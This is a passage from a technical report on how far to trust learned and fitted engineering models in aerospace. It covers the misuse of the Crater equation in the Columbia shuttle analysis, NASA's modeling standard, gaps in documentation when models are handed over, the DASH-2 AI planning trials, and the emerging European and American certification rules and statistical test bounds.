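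*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala et al., 2025) compared these methods on a turbulence formula with two inputs. Inside the training range, the Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.00002, compared with 0.0005 for an ensemble of networks. Outside it, the two were about equally accurate, and the ensemble scored best on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. The ensemble is also more practical for large problems, because doubling the training data increases the computation needed to train an exact Gaussian process about eightfold. The test used noise-free data from a known formula, so real flows would probably be harder.

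Developers can help training by penalizing a network for breaking the flow equations, or by making its predictions independent of the orientation of the coordinate axes. Lei and colleagues note that training with such physical constraints does not guarantee reliable predictions for new cases. The straight line for lift even agrees with a physical theory, but the theory's assumptions fail at stall.

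Physics is better used to check each prediction. Lei and colleagues pass the surrogate's output to an ordinary solver, which corrects it until it almost satisfies the flow equations. On 16,399 test flows, this reduced the 95th-percentile error in lift coefficient from 0.056 to 0.000036. The solver reached its target within 12 seconds in 96.75% of cases, and the engineer knows that it did not in the other 533. In a separate timing test on 200 flows, the combination was typically 5.8 times faster than starting the same solver from uniform flow. This speedup is much smaller than those usually claimed for surrogates, but it was measured at equal accuracy.

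The check covers only the equations in the solver. These include a standard turbulence model, so a corrected prediction can still show the air separating in the wrong place. Only an experiment or a more detailed simulation would reveal that error. Design teams can often wait for either, but engineers supporting a flight may have only days. NASA's engineers were in that position in 2003, when they assessed damage to the space shuttle Columbia using a model far outside the data it had been fitted to.

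## Crater and the loss of Columbia: a fitted model used outside its range

Crater was an equation, not a machine-learning model, for predicting how deeply debris would dig into the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles. Engineers had fitted it to impact tests, so like a learned surrogate it was valid only near the test data. In January 2003 they applied it to a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than anything in those tests.

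The foam broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch on January 16 and hit the left wing. During re-entry on February 1, superheated air entered through a hole in the wing's leading edge and melted the aluminum structure inside. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to the way NASA was run as to the foam.

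### The equation and its limits

Crater calculates the depth *p* of the damage as

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *f*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*s*^(1/4) × *t*^(1/6)).

Here *L*, *d* and *f* are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and *s* and *t* are the strength and density of the tile. *V* is the component of the debris's velocity perpendicular to the tile, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating.

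The equation goes back to 1966, when engineers on the Apollo program used regression to fit a formula for tiny meteoroids hitting metal. Others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. NASA used it mostly on launch days, to judge whether ice falling off the tank was dangerous.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the conditions in which engineers had checked Crater with those of the Columbia analysis:

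| Quantity | Checked range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The Board's best estimate of the debris's volume was 1,200 cubic inches, and the analysts' larger estimate during the flight was 1,920 cubic inches. These are 400 and 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested bigger pieces because engineers did not believe such debris could hit the shuttle. The tests also used single tiles, while the shuttle's tiles were installed in groups.

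Density, speed and proportions were all within range, so someone checking the inputs one by one would have found only the diameter out of range. The largest test block measured 3 by 1 by 1 inches. For a piece 20 inches long and 6 inches across, with the same density and speed, the equation predicts damage about 6.3 times as deep. No test had shown whether depth keeps increasing with size in this way.

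The coating speed *V*₀, the speed at which foam breaks the tile's coating, was just as uncertain. According to the team's briefing slide, it is about 200 feet per second for a piece of three cubic inches and varies with size. The analysts put the foam's speed at about 750 feet per second and its angle to the surface at less than 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, the speed perpendicular to the tile is 750 × sin 20°, or 257 feet per second, and at 15 degrees it is 194. With a coating speed of 200, the equation predicts some penetration at 20 degrees and none at 15. If a much larger piece had a coating speed of only 100, the predicted depth at 20 degrees would double.

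### An alarming result, explained away

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who assessed the strike, discounted the result for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had predicted deeper damage than occurred, so the team considered it *conservative*, meaning it errs on the safe side. Crater also does not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which the team expected to stop the foam.

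The first reason was weak because the evidence that Crater was conservative came from the same small pieces as the equation. According to the slide, Crater overestimates penetration of the tile's coating, but foam that gets through the coating can do significant damage. A large piece was more likely to get through.

The second reason was plausible because the dense layer does resist impacts, but the Board found that the team had no theory or experiment to show that it would stop a piece this large. Later calculations depended on the assumption that it would. For example, when engineers calculated how re-entry would heat a gouge 7 inches wide and 30 inches long near the landing gear door, they assumed that the gouge ended at the dense layer and found no burn-through.

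The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used the program only twice before, and had reservations about using it for this foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston, and nobody consulted the more experienced analysts in California. Crater was quick and was the official tool. More detailed impact simulations existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this purpose because checking them against tests took too long.

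### A tile model and a leading edge

The hole that destroyed Columbia was in the leading edge of the wing, which consists of panels of *reinforced carbon-carbon* rather than tile. This hard composite can crack or shatter, so a formula for the depth of a gouge in soft tile is of little use for predicting damage to it. In a press briefing published by SpaceRef, Board member Sally Ride said that Crater was not intended for impacts on this material, and that the engineers had discussed it very little.

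The team had a similar equation for the leading-edge panels. Its developers had checked it in 1984 using ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, to help designers decide how thick the panels should be. For Columbia, it predicted that debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at an angle above 15 degrees. One of the 15 possible foam paths the team considered ended at the leading edge at an angle of 21 degrees.

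The engineers discounted this prediction too. They judged that the foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees because foam is less dense than ice. But the piece of foam was much larger than the ice cylinders used in the tests. At the Board's estimate of its size, it weighed about 1.67 pounds, some 22 times as much as a cylinder, which weighs about 0.075 pounds. At equal speed it would carry 22 times the energy. Soft foam spreads the blow over a larger area, which reduces the damage, but nobody calculated by how much. Some of the engineers were uncomfortable with the judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

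### How the warning got lost

The team knew that it was using Crater far outside its tests. The people who decided what to do about the foam never heard this at the meeting where they discussed the results:

| Step | What people learned about Crater's limits |
|---|---|
| Slide for the briefing on January 24 | The last line compares 1,920 cubic inches with 3 in the tests |
| Briefing for the engineering support office, 7 a.m., 40 minutes | The team stressed the difference in size and the uncertainty about where the foam had hit |
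| Mission managers' meeting, 8 a.m., about three minutes on the foam | Crater was the "official evaluation tool"; the foam's size, angle and point of impact were uncertain |
| Official minutes of that meeting | Nothing about the foam |

The head of the support office summarized the analysis for the mission managers without showing the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but only about the tool's inputs, so a listener could reasonably conclude that the tool itself was sound. He reported possible tile damage but no burn-through. When the chair of the meeting asked whether this was only a matter of repairs after landing, he agreed, and nobody asked a technical question.

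### Was the slide to blame?

Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, analyzed the slide for the Board. Its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte pointed out that the title refers to the choice of test models, although it sounds reassuring about the damage. The slide spreads 11 short sentences over several levels of bullet points and puts the difference in size at the bottom. The words "significant" and "significantly" appear five times, with meanings that range from a detectable effect to damage that would kill the crew. Tufte suggested a title saying that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant.

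Tufte's *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports* argues that engineers should write technical reports instead of slides. Two official boards that reviewed NASA's slides agreed. Others blame the people who made the slide. IEEE ProComm's *Engineering by PowerPoint* (2019) describes how a consultancy redesigned it in PowerPoint, presenting the tests as three experiments and stating clearly that they were insufficient to support claims about the shuttle's safety.

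William Drenttel, writing in Design Observer (2003), doubted that PowerPoint was a major contributor to the accident. Many people at NASA and Boeing had thought the foam was dangerous, and in Drenttel's view NASA's culture led managers to ignore them. Tufte did not claim that PowerPoint caused the accident, and has put much of the blame on poor engineering analysis and decisions on the ground.

The order of events supports Drenttel. On January 17, before any analysis had started, managers were recording a low level of concern. On January 22 they decided not to ask the military for pictures of the wing, although the team wanted them. Engineers had to show that the pictures were "mandatory", which was hard to do without having them. The slide was presented at a briefing on January 24, the ninth day of the flight. NASA later studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued the crew,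 and the Board concluded that this was conceivable if managers had been certain of the damage before the seventh day. A better slide would therefore probably have come too late, but Crater's alarming prediction was available by the fifth day.

Schedule pressure may also have mattered. NASA wanted to launch a section of the space station on February 19, 2004, and by December 2002 it had no slack left in its schedule. The chair of the managers' meeting was also responsible for preparing the next shuttle launch, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. The Board wrote only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions. There is stronger evidence that managers had grown used to foam strikes and no longer saw them as a serious danger.

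Timothy B. Lee gives a more general explanation in *Bottom-up Thinker*. Managers have to shorten what they pass on, and they tend to cut bad news more than good. After several layers of management, the people at the top get a far too favorable picture. This could also happen with written reports, though a report at least keeps the caveat where someone can look it up.

### Firing foam at a wing panel

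On July 7, 2003, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a panel from the leading edge of Atlantis. The block hit at 777 feet per second, at an angle of about 25 degrees, and punched a hole 16 inches square. Warwick reports that the testers were surprised. The flat side of the block hit this time, whereas in an earlier test a corner had hit first and the panel had only cracked. Crater has no input for which part of the debris hits first.

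The equation based on ice had predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, so the prediction that the engineers overruled was right in this test. The hole showed that their main argument, that foam was too light to break a panel, was wrong. But one hole does not validate the equation, and the test angle was steeper than the 21 degrees they had considered. The Board also found, in findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, that the panels were much stronger than their specifications required, and that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for judging debris damage.

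Engineers also simulated the physics of the impact in detail, and *Test and Analysis Correlation of Form Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* compares such a simulation with the panel test. Such a model takes more work than a fitted equation, but it can represent the block's shape and orientation.

### NASA's standard for models

NASA responded with a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. An interim version appeared in 2006 and a full one in 2008, although five of NASA's ten centers opposed its adoption. NASA said the interim version was meant to ensure that the credibility of results "is properly conveyed to those making critical decisions". The current version is 7009B, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024).

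The 2008 version rates a result on eight factors:

- **Verification:** whether the program solves its equations correctly.
- **Validation:** whether its results match the real world.
- **Input pedigree:** how good the input data are.
- **Results uncertainty:** how well the engineers know the possible error.
- **Results robustness:** how much the result changes when the inputs change.
- **Use history:** how the model has performed in similar uses.
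- **Management:** how well the organization controls the model and its versions.
- **People qualifications:** how much training and experience the users have.

Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes the current standard's rating scale, which runs from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A 4 for validation means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operating range. Crater might have earned a respectable rating for small pieces of ice, but its prediction for Columbia would have rated at or near 0 because nobody had data on foam of that size. The rating therefore has to apply to a particular result, and even a model that has passed needs a new assessment for each new kind of use.

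The 2008 version also requires reports to decision makers to include an estimate of the uncertainty, or a statement that no estimate exists, and an explicit warning if the model was used outside its limits. Under these rules, the factor of 640 would have belonged in the summary for the mission managers. The rules cannot guarantee that someone giving a three-minute oral summary will repeat the warning, or that a manager will act on it.

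The standard covers modeling and simulation across NASA's activities, so its general requirements should also apply to a learned surrogate that replaces a simulation. A draft NASA handbook (2026) adds an appendix on *use statements*, which describe a model's intended use. Applying the ratings to learned models is harder. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, note that there is no standard form yet for evidence that a surrogate is credible. A committee of the engineering society ASME is working on a framework for learned models. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* lists making a single framework fit very different uses as one difficulty.

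### What carries over to learned models

A safety margin measured on test data may disappear outside the range of that data, whether the model is an equation or a neural network. If a surrogate model has overestimated the load on a wing in every test so far, an engineer who therefore subtracts a little from its prediction for a very different wing repeats the Debris Assessment Team's mistake. The remedy is to collect data from the new conditions. Engineers did this when they adapted the equation from metal to tiles, but they had no such data when they went from small test pieces to a block the size of a suitcase.

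Crater's limits were much easier to see than a network's. The equation has only a few inputs, whose permitted values can be listed in a table, and anyone can see from it that doubling the size of the debris doubles the depth of the damage. Nobody can write such a table for the pixels that a runway network takes as input. Crater's users also knew its range, while users of learned models are often told much less.

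The Columbia case is also a poor argument for trusting human judgment over a model, because people overruled a warning from Crater. The Air Force's target recognizer, by contrast, gave wrong answers with high confidence. The piece of foam that struck Columbia was larger than any in Crater's data or the engineers' experience, so the best response was to get more evidence, starting with pictures of the wing.

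The engineers had days to question Crater's result. Design teams that use learned surrogates usually have time to question their results too, and they also pass summaries to managers, so a standard like NASA's suits them fairly well. When a network steers an aircraft, there is no time to brief anyone on its outputs before they take effect, so it needs runtime assurance instead.

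## Handover of learned models: what users are not told

Unlike the engineers who ran Crater, people who receive a learned model from another team may not know its limits. They may get a file of weights and one accuracy figure, with no record of where the training data came from or when the model fails.

### The mismatch study

*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) collects examples of the problems this causes. The researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, with funding from the US Department of Defense. Between November 2019 and July 2020, they interviewed 20 people who had built or deployed working systems that contain learned models. They asked for examples of *mismatch*, which they defined as a problem that arises from a wrong assumption about part of the system and that sharing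 information would have prevented.

The interviews produced 140 mismatches and 232 instances of missing information, because one mismatch could have several causes. Lewis and colleagues sorted these into seven categories with 34 subcategories:

| Subject of the missing information | Share | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications (17% each) |
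| Computers and setting in which the model runs | 16% | Records of how the model behaves in use (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | The goal the model should serve (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected it (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Data the model receives in use | 8% | Statistics describing it (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How developers prepared it from raw data (62%) |

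Only about 12 of the 232 instances directly concerned the model's limitations and the decisions behind it. But several of the other gaps also make it harder for users to tell where a model is valid. For example, users who don't know when the developers collected the training images can't know that a runway detector was trained without any images of snow.

One software engineer who had to move models from R to other programming languages got "weird failures" because R and Python handle floating-point numbers differently. The engineer had to discover by debugging that the prototypes depended on R's arithmetic, much as the proofs about ACAS Xu depended on exact numbers.

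A member of an operations team described prototypes that received their data after a long chain of programs had rearranged it. In deployment the data was supposed to come straight from the sensor, so someone had to rebuild that chain on board. If they missed or changed a step, the model would receive inputs unlike those it had learned from.

Developers also lacked information from users. One data scientist had to investigate bad predictions without the input data that had caused them, and so could not reproduce the errors.

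Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 people, 15 of whom they had already interviewed. Thirty of the 31 rated information about a model's decisions and limitations as important or very important. This is weak confirmation, because the respondents rated almost everything else as important too. The study also left out problems that better communication could not have solved, such as too little training data, so it can't show what share of failures come from poor handovers. It has especially little input from operations staff. When asked to suggest someone in operations, most interviewees could not identify anyone on their team.

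Some of the details are now dated. Lewis and colleagues already noted a trend toward running models as separate network services, which hides differences between programming languages. The problem of missing test cases led to more lasting work.

### Turning expectations into tests

The institute first turned its findings into eight *descriptors*, files in which teams record facts about the data, the model and the computers in a form that software can compare. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) describes these files and TEC, an open-source tool that uses them to detect mismatches.

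The institute also worked with the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center on a process called *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation* (MLTE, pronounced "melt"), which Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), in *MLTEing Models*, introduced. In the current version, MLTE 2.6.0, it works roughly as follows:

1. Developers meet the people who will use the model and record what they agree on a "negotiation card".
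2. They turn each requirement into a test case with data, a measurement and a condition for passing.
3. Software runs the tests, stores the results and produces a report.
4. If the results are unsatisfactory, the two sides negotiate again. If they are satisfactory, the user receives the tests along with the model and can repeat them later.

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. "It should work anywhere in the garden" becomes a requirement for at least 90% accuracy on pictures from each section. The garden lends visitors devices that sometimes lose the red, green or blue part of an image, so another test removes each color in turn and checks whether accuracy falls.

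The app passes the color test if its results show no statistically significant difference, but a small test can easily miss a real one. If the app identified 18 of 20 normal pictures but only 14 of 20 damaged ones, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level, and the app would pass.

MLTE's developers had not evaluated it in practice when they published it in 2023. By 2024 several teams in one organization had adopted it because many of their models were failing during integration, testing and operations. Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that users found more requirements and caught failures earlier. These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's developers, who give no failure counts from before and after adoption. Lewis described a plan to pass test evidence from contractors to the government's own testers and to measure whether this gets systems into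 service sooner.

### What model cards leave out

Developers who publish a model for anyone to use cannot negotiate with every user, so many attach a *model card*, a short document describing the model's purpose, how they trained and tested it, and where it may fail. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed all 32,111 cards they found in October 2022 among 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

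| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most-downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Since more than half of the models had no card, only about one model in 13 came with a limitations section. When developers reported test results, they tended to give averages over the whole test set.

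Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards increased downloads. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the comparison group. They rose by only 2.2% in the other batch of 26, about the same as in the comparison group, though the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect.

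Downloads are a poor measure of safe use. A card that clearly states a model's limits should deter people whose purpose the model doesn't suit, which could reduce downloads.

Cards for popular models have become more common, but their warnings are often vague. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models with public weights in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety information. Much of it was general, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no explanation of how anyone had tested this or under which conditions the model failed. Smaller reviews found similar gaps. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular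 cards. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that almost all cards covered intended uses but fewer covered limitations.

These are mostly general-purpose models. An aircraft supplier would deliver documents under a contract, and those may well be better.

### Do people act on stated limits?

Even a complete card helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, reports that missing documentation often made it harder to pass knowledge between teams. This suggests that people want the information, but doesn't show whether they would act on it.

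Experiments with users give mixed results. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 members of the British public an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some participants first learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the system's assessment. Their trust in individual assessments differed somewhat, but not consistently, from that of participants given the least information.

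Ventura and colleagues concluded that which cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched the system's performance, and the introductory information explained about 3%. Part of this gap probably arose because several of the performance measures themselves differed between sets. The figures for the raw trust ratings were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

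More specific warnings may work better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested the effect of telling people about particular patterns in an AI system's mistakes. Accuracy rose in two of three tasks, partly because people overrode the AI where it was likely to fail. Accuracy did not rise significantly in the third task, classifying satellite images, which is the closest of the three to aerospace work.

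In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked participants to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a computer that was right in only 60% of cases. The computer failed under one condition, which participants were not told about. Those who first saw information about dust storms, navigation satellites and the probe's entry angle made better decisions and were better at working out when the advice was wrong.

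The participants were online volunteers who did not need experience with the task. None of these experiments tested engineers deciding whether to install a model in an aircraft, so it is still unknown how such engineers respond to a stated limit.

### Two accounts of DASH-2

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held an experiment called DASH-2 in Las Vegas. Seven teams had two weeks to build AI tools that recommend which available weapon system to use against a target. The Air Force then compared crews using these tools with crews working without them.

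Henley (2025) reports in the official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, that the AI tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people did, and had accuracy "on par with human performance".

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that led the experiment, gave reporters a more cautious account. The AI had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, and people had produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per second. But Claude said that not all of the AI's plans were viable. For example, a plan might include a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.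 Claude blamed the short development time and expected people to keep checking such plans for the foreseeable future.

Both accounts could be true if the human crews also made many mistakes, but neither gives the crews' error rate. The press release hints at the problem when it says that one change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This means 30% of that tool's recommendations were invalid, but a reader could easily take the sentence as good news.

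Checking the plans uses up much of the time saved. Suppose seven of the AI's ten plans are viable and a person needs one minute to check each plan. The crew has seven good plans after about ten minutes. If all three human plans are good and need no checking, the AI's advantage is a factor of about four, not 400. If each check takes five minutes, the AI takes longer than the humans per good plan. Subtle errors like the one in Claude's example are likely to take longer to find.

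### Where a caveat disappears

Suppose a tool like those in DASH-2 produces viable plans 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% under cloud. (These figures are invented.) The developers know both numbers, but this information could be lost at four points before it reaches a later user.

**An average replaces the results for each condition.** If four-fifths of the test problems have clear weather, the tool scores 84% overall, and a report with only this figure hides the failure under cloud. The remedy is to set a passing score for each condition, as in the flower example. This clearly works for finding failures, since separate results showed how badly the runway networks did at night. It also requires more testing. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate of at most 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, so showing it in each of ten conditions takes 3,000.

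A model's limits can get lost when someone summarizes its test report. An officer preparing a briefing may shorten "84%, but 40% under cloud" to "about as accurate as our staff". One countermeasure is to name someone who knows the test results and must approve every summary of them. None of the studies described here measured whether this works. At the Columbia briefing, the person who summarized the analysis left out its main limit, which suggests that the approver should also attend the meeting where managers decide.

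If another unit reuses the tool in a region where 60% of problems involve cloud, the success rate falls to 62%, although the software has not changed. Documentation also tends to shrink when developers adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the model card of an original model was on average about twice as long as that of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. A shorter card may refer readers to the original, but then they have to look up the limits themselves.

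Users can counter this by repeating the test on site, with local data, before relying on the model. Even a small test can reveal a large drop in performance. If 31 of 50 local plans were viable, the true rate would probably be between 48% and 74%, well below the advertised 84%. There is good evidence that tests in new settings expose failures, such as the collapse in vehicle recognition when the scene changed. It is not known how many failures in service such tests prevent, and 50 trials would miss most rare failures.

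When a sensor changes, even the 95% figure for clear weather may no longer apply. A new infrared camera, for example, may produce darker images than the old one. A machine-checked input limit guards against this by making the software refuse or flag data from outside the tested conditions. The simplest version compares the sensor's model number with a list of tested sensors.

Lewis and colleagues proposed a statistical version that compares the data a model receives with its training data. Suppose half of the training images were bright, 30% medium and 20% dark. Among 200 images from the new camera, engineers would expect 100, 60 and 40, but they count 60, 60 and 80. The *chi-square* statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

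(60 − 100)²/100 + (60 − 60)²/60 + (80 − 40)²/40 = 56.

With three groups, a value above about 6 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the software raises an alarm. But the test shows only that brightness has changed, not that the model now fails. With 200,000 images, the software would raise an alarm even if the share of bright images had risen from 50% to 51%.

The tests of monitors on runway images gave mixed evidence for such automatic checks. Checking the camera's model number is a more dependable way to detect a replaced camera, if someone keeps the list up to date. This check can't detect a dirty lens, and after an alarm someone still has to test the learned model with the new camera.

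## Civil certification: European and American rules for learned components

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its civil rules for learned components in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general requirements first and will then adapt them to each part of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual projects and expects standards to follow. Both agencies are beginning with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

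### What binds and what is still a proposal

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. EASA (2026) explained that Article 108 of the act amends the EU's basic aviation law. The act's requirements for high-risk systems therefore reach aviation through EASA's own rules, most of which do not exist yet.

EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data and assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence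 consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

EASA has developed its technical guidance in a concept paper that it revises every few years. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3, or "advanced automation". At Level 3, the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

| Document | Status | Does it bind anyone? |
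|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, applied in stages | Yes, in aviation through EASA's rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026 | No |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Only where EASA writes it into the conditions for a project |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on August 12, 2026 | No |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | No |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No |
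| FAA issue papers | Agreed for each project | Only the project concerned |

Companies can apply for certification before the rules are final. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA sets special conditions for such projects, based on the concept paper. For now, EASA accepts only components that are below design assurance levels A and B and were trained offline on examples labeled with the right answers. These limits exclude GE's runway alignment system, which is level A, and agents like those on the X-62A, which were trained by reinforcement learning.

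### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean, the company behind the Florida landing flights, added a second V for learning, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps. For a runway detector, they would look like this:

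1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the detector must do, how often it may fail and in which conditions it must work.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label images and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the candidate networks, the measures of success and the computers for training.
4. **Training.** They train the candidates, compare them on the validation set and pick one.
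5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen network on the test set and pass its failures to the safety analysts.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. **Inference model verification.** They check that the converted network is fast enough and still as accurate.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
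9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system against the original requirements.

Steps 6 and 7 address the risk that changes made to save memory will alter a network's answers, a risk that is smaller in ordinary software. For example, engineers may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart, and each weight is rounded to one of them. EASA wants evidence that no such change degrades the model.

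EASA also asks for robustness, meaning that the network should keep working properly despite noise, small changes in the input and abnormal conditions. Proof tools like those used on ACAS Xu can supply some of the evidence of robustness for small networks. Engineers also need explanations that let them investigate why the network behaves as it does, and pilots must know enough about an output to decide whether to use it.

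### What 100,000 test images can prove

One of EASA's objectives calls for a *generalization bound*, a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data already seen. The simplest one comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a network is wrong on a share *m* of *n* independent test images, and its true error rate is *q*. Then

P(|*m* − *q*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²).

For 95% confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for *t*:

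*t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*).

With 100,000 images, *t* is √(3.69 / 200,000), or 0.0043. A network that gets 1% of the images wrong therefore has a true error rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. The number of weights does not affect this range, because the test images played no part in training.

The strictest target is one failure in a billion flight hours. If the network made no mistakes in the test, Hoeffding's inequality would still only bound its error rate at 0.43%. Even if the aircraft relied on only one image per hour, this would be 4.3 million times the target. Lowering this bound to one in a billion would take 1.8 billion billion images, which a computer would need 58 years to check at a billion images per second.

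Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare errors because it has to hold for every possible error rate. If a test finds no errors, the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter bound of 0.003%, which is still 30,000 times the target.

Another kind of bound uses the training data, so engineers would not have to set any images aside. But training picks the network that fits those images best, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have picked. A network the size of those in ACAS Xu has 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, which makes 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. Allowing for all of them changes the formula to

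*t* = √((416,000 × ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*n*) = 1.2.

The true error rate is then guaranteed only to be within 120 percentage points of the measured one, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but using a separate test set is a much simpler way to get a useful number.

A test set loses some of its value each time a team uses it. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same images can invalidate the guarantee. If a team tests 100 finished networks and keeps the best, the 40 in the formula becomes 4,000 and *t* rises from 0.43 to 0.64 percentage points. If the team also redesigns its networks in response to the results, even this larger figure no longer holds.

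The most serious problem is that images from one landing are not independent, since a dirty windshield affects them all. Suppose the 100,000 images come from 100 landings. Engineers can still use the inequality if they calculate the error rate of each landing and treat the landings as the independent trials. With *n* = 100, *t* is 14 percentage points. Reducing *t* to 0.43 percentage points again would take 100,000 landings, and landings at one airport in one week would not be independent either.

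### Dividing up the ODD

EASA also expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set". The data should be complete, with examples from every part of the ODD, and representative, with each condition appearing as often as it does in operation. These aims conflict somewhat. If half of a test set shows night landings, it covers night well, but engineers have to reweight the results before estimating a failure rate for an airline that mostly flies by day.

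Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to measure completeness for VerticalCAS, a research system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They cut the range of each variable into small intervals, called bins, and counted the combinations:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
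| Height difference | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
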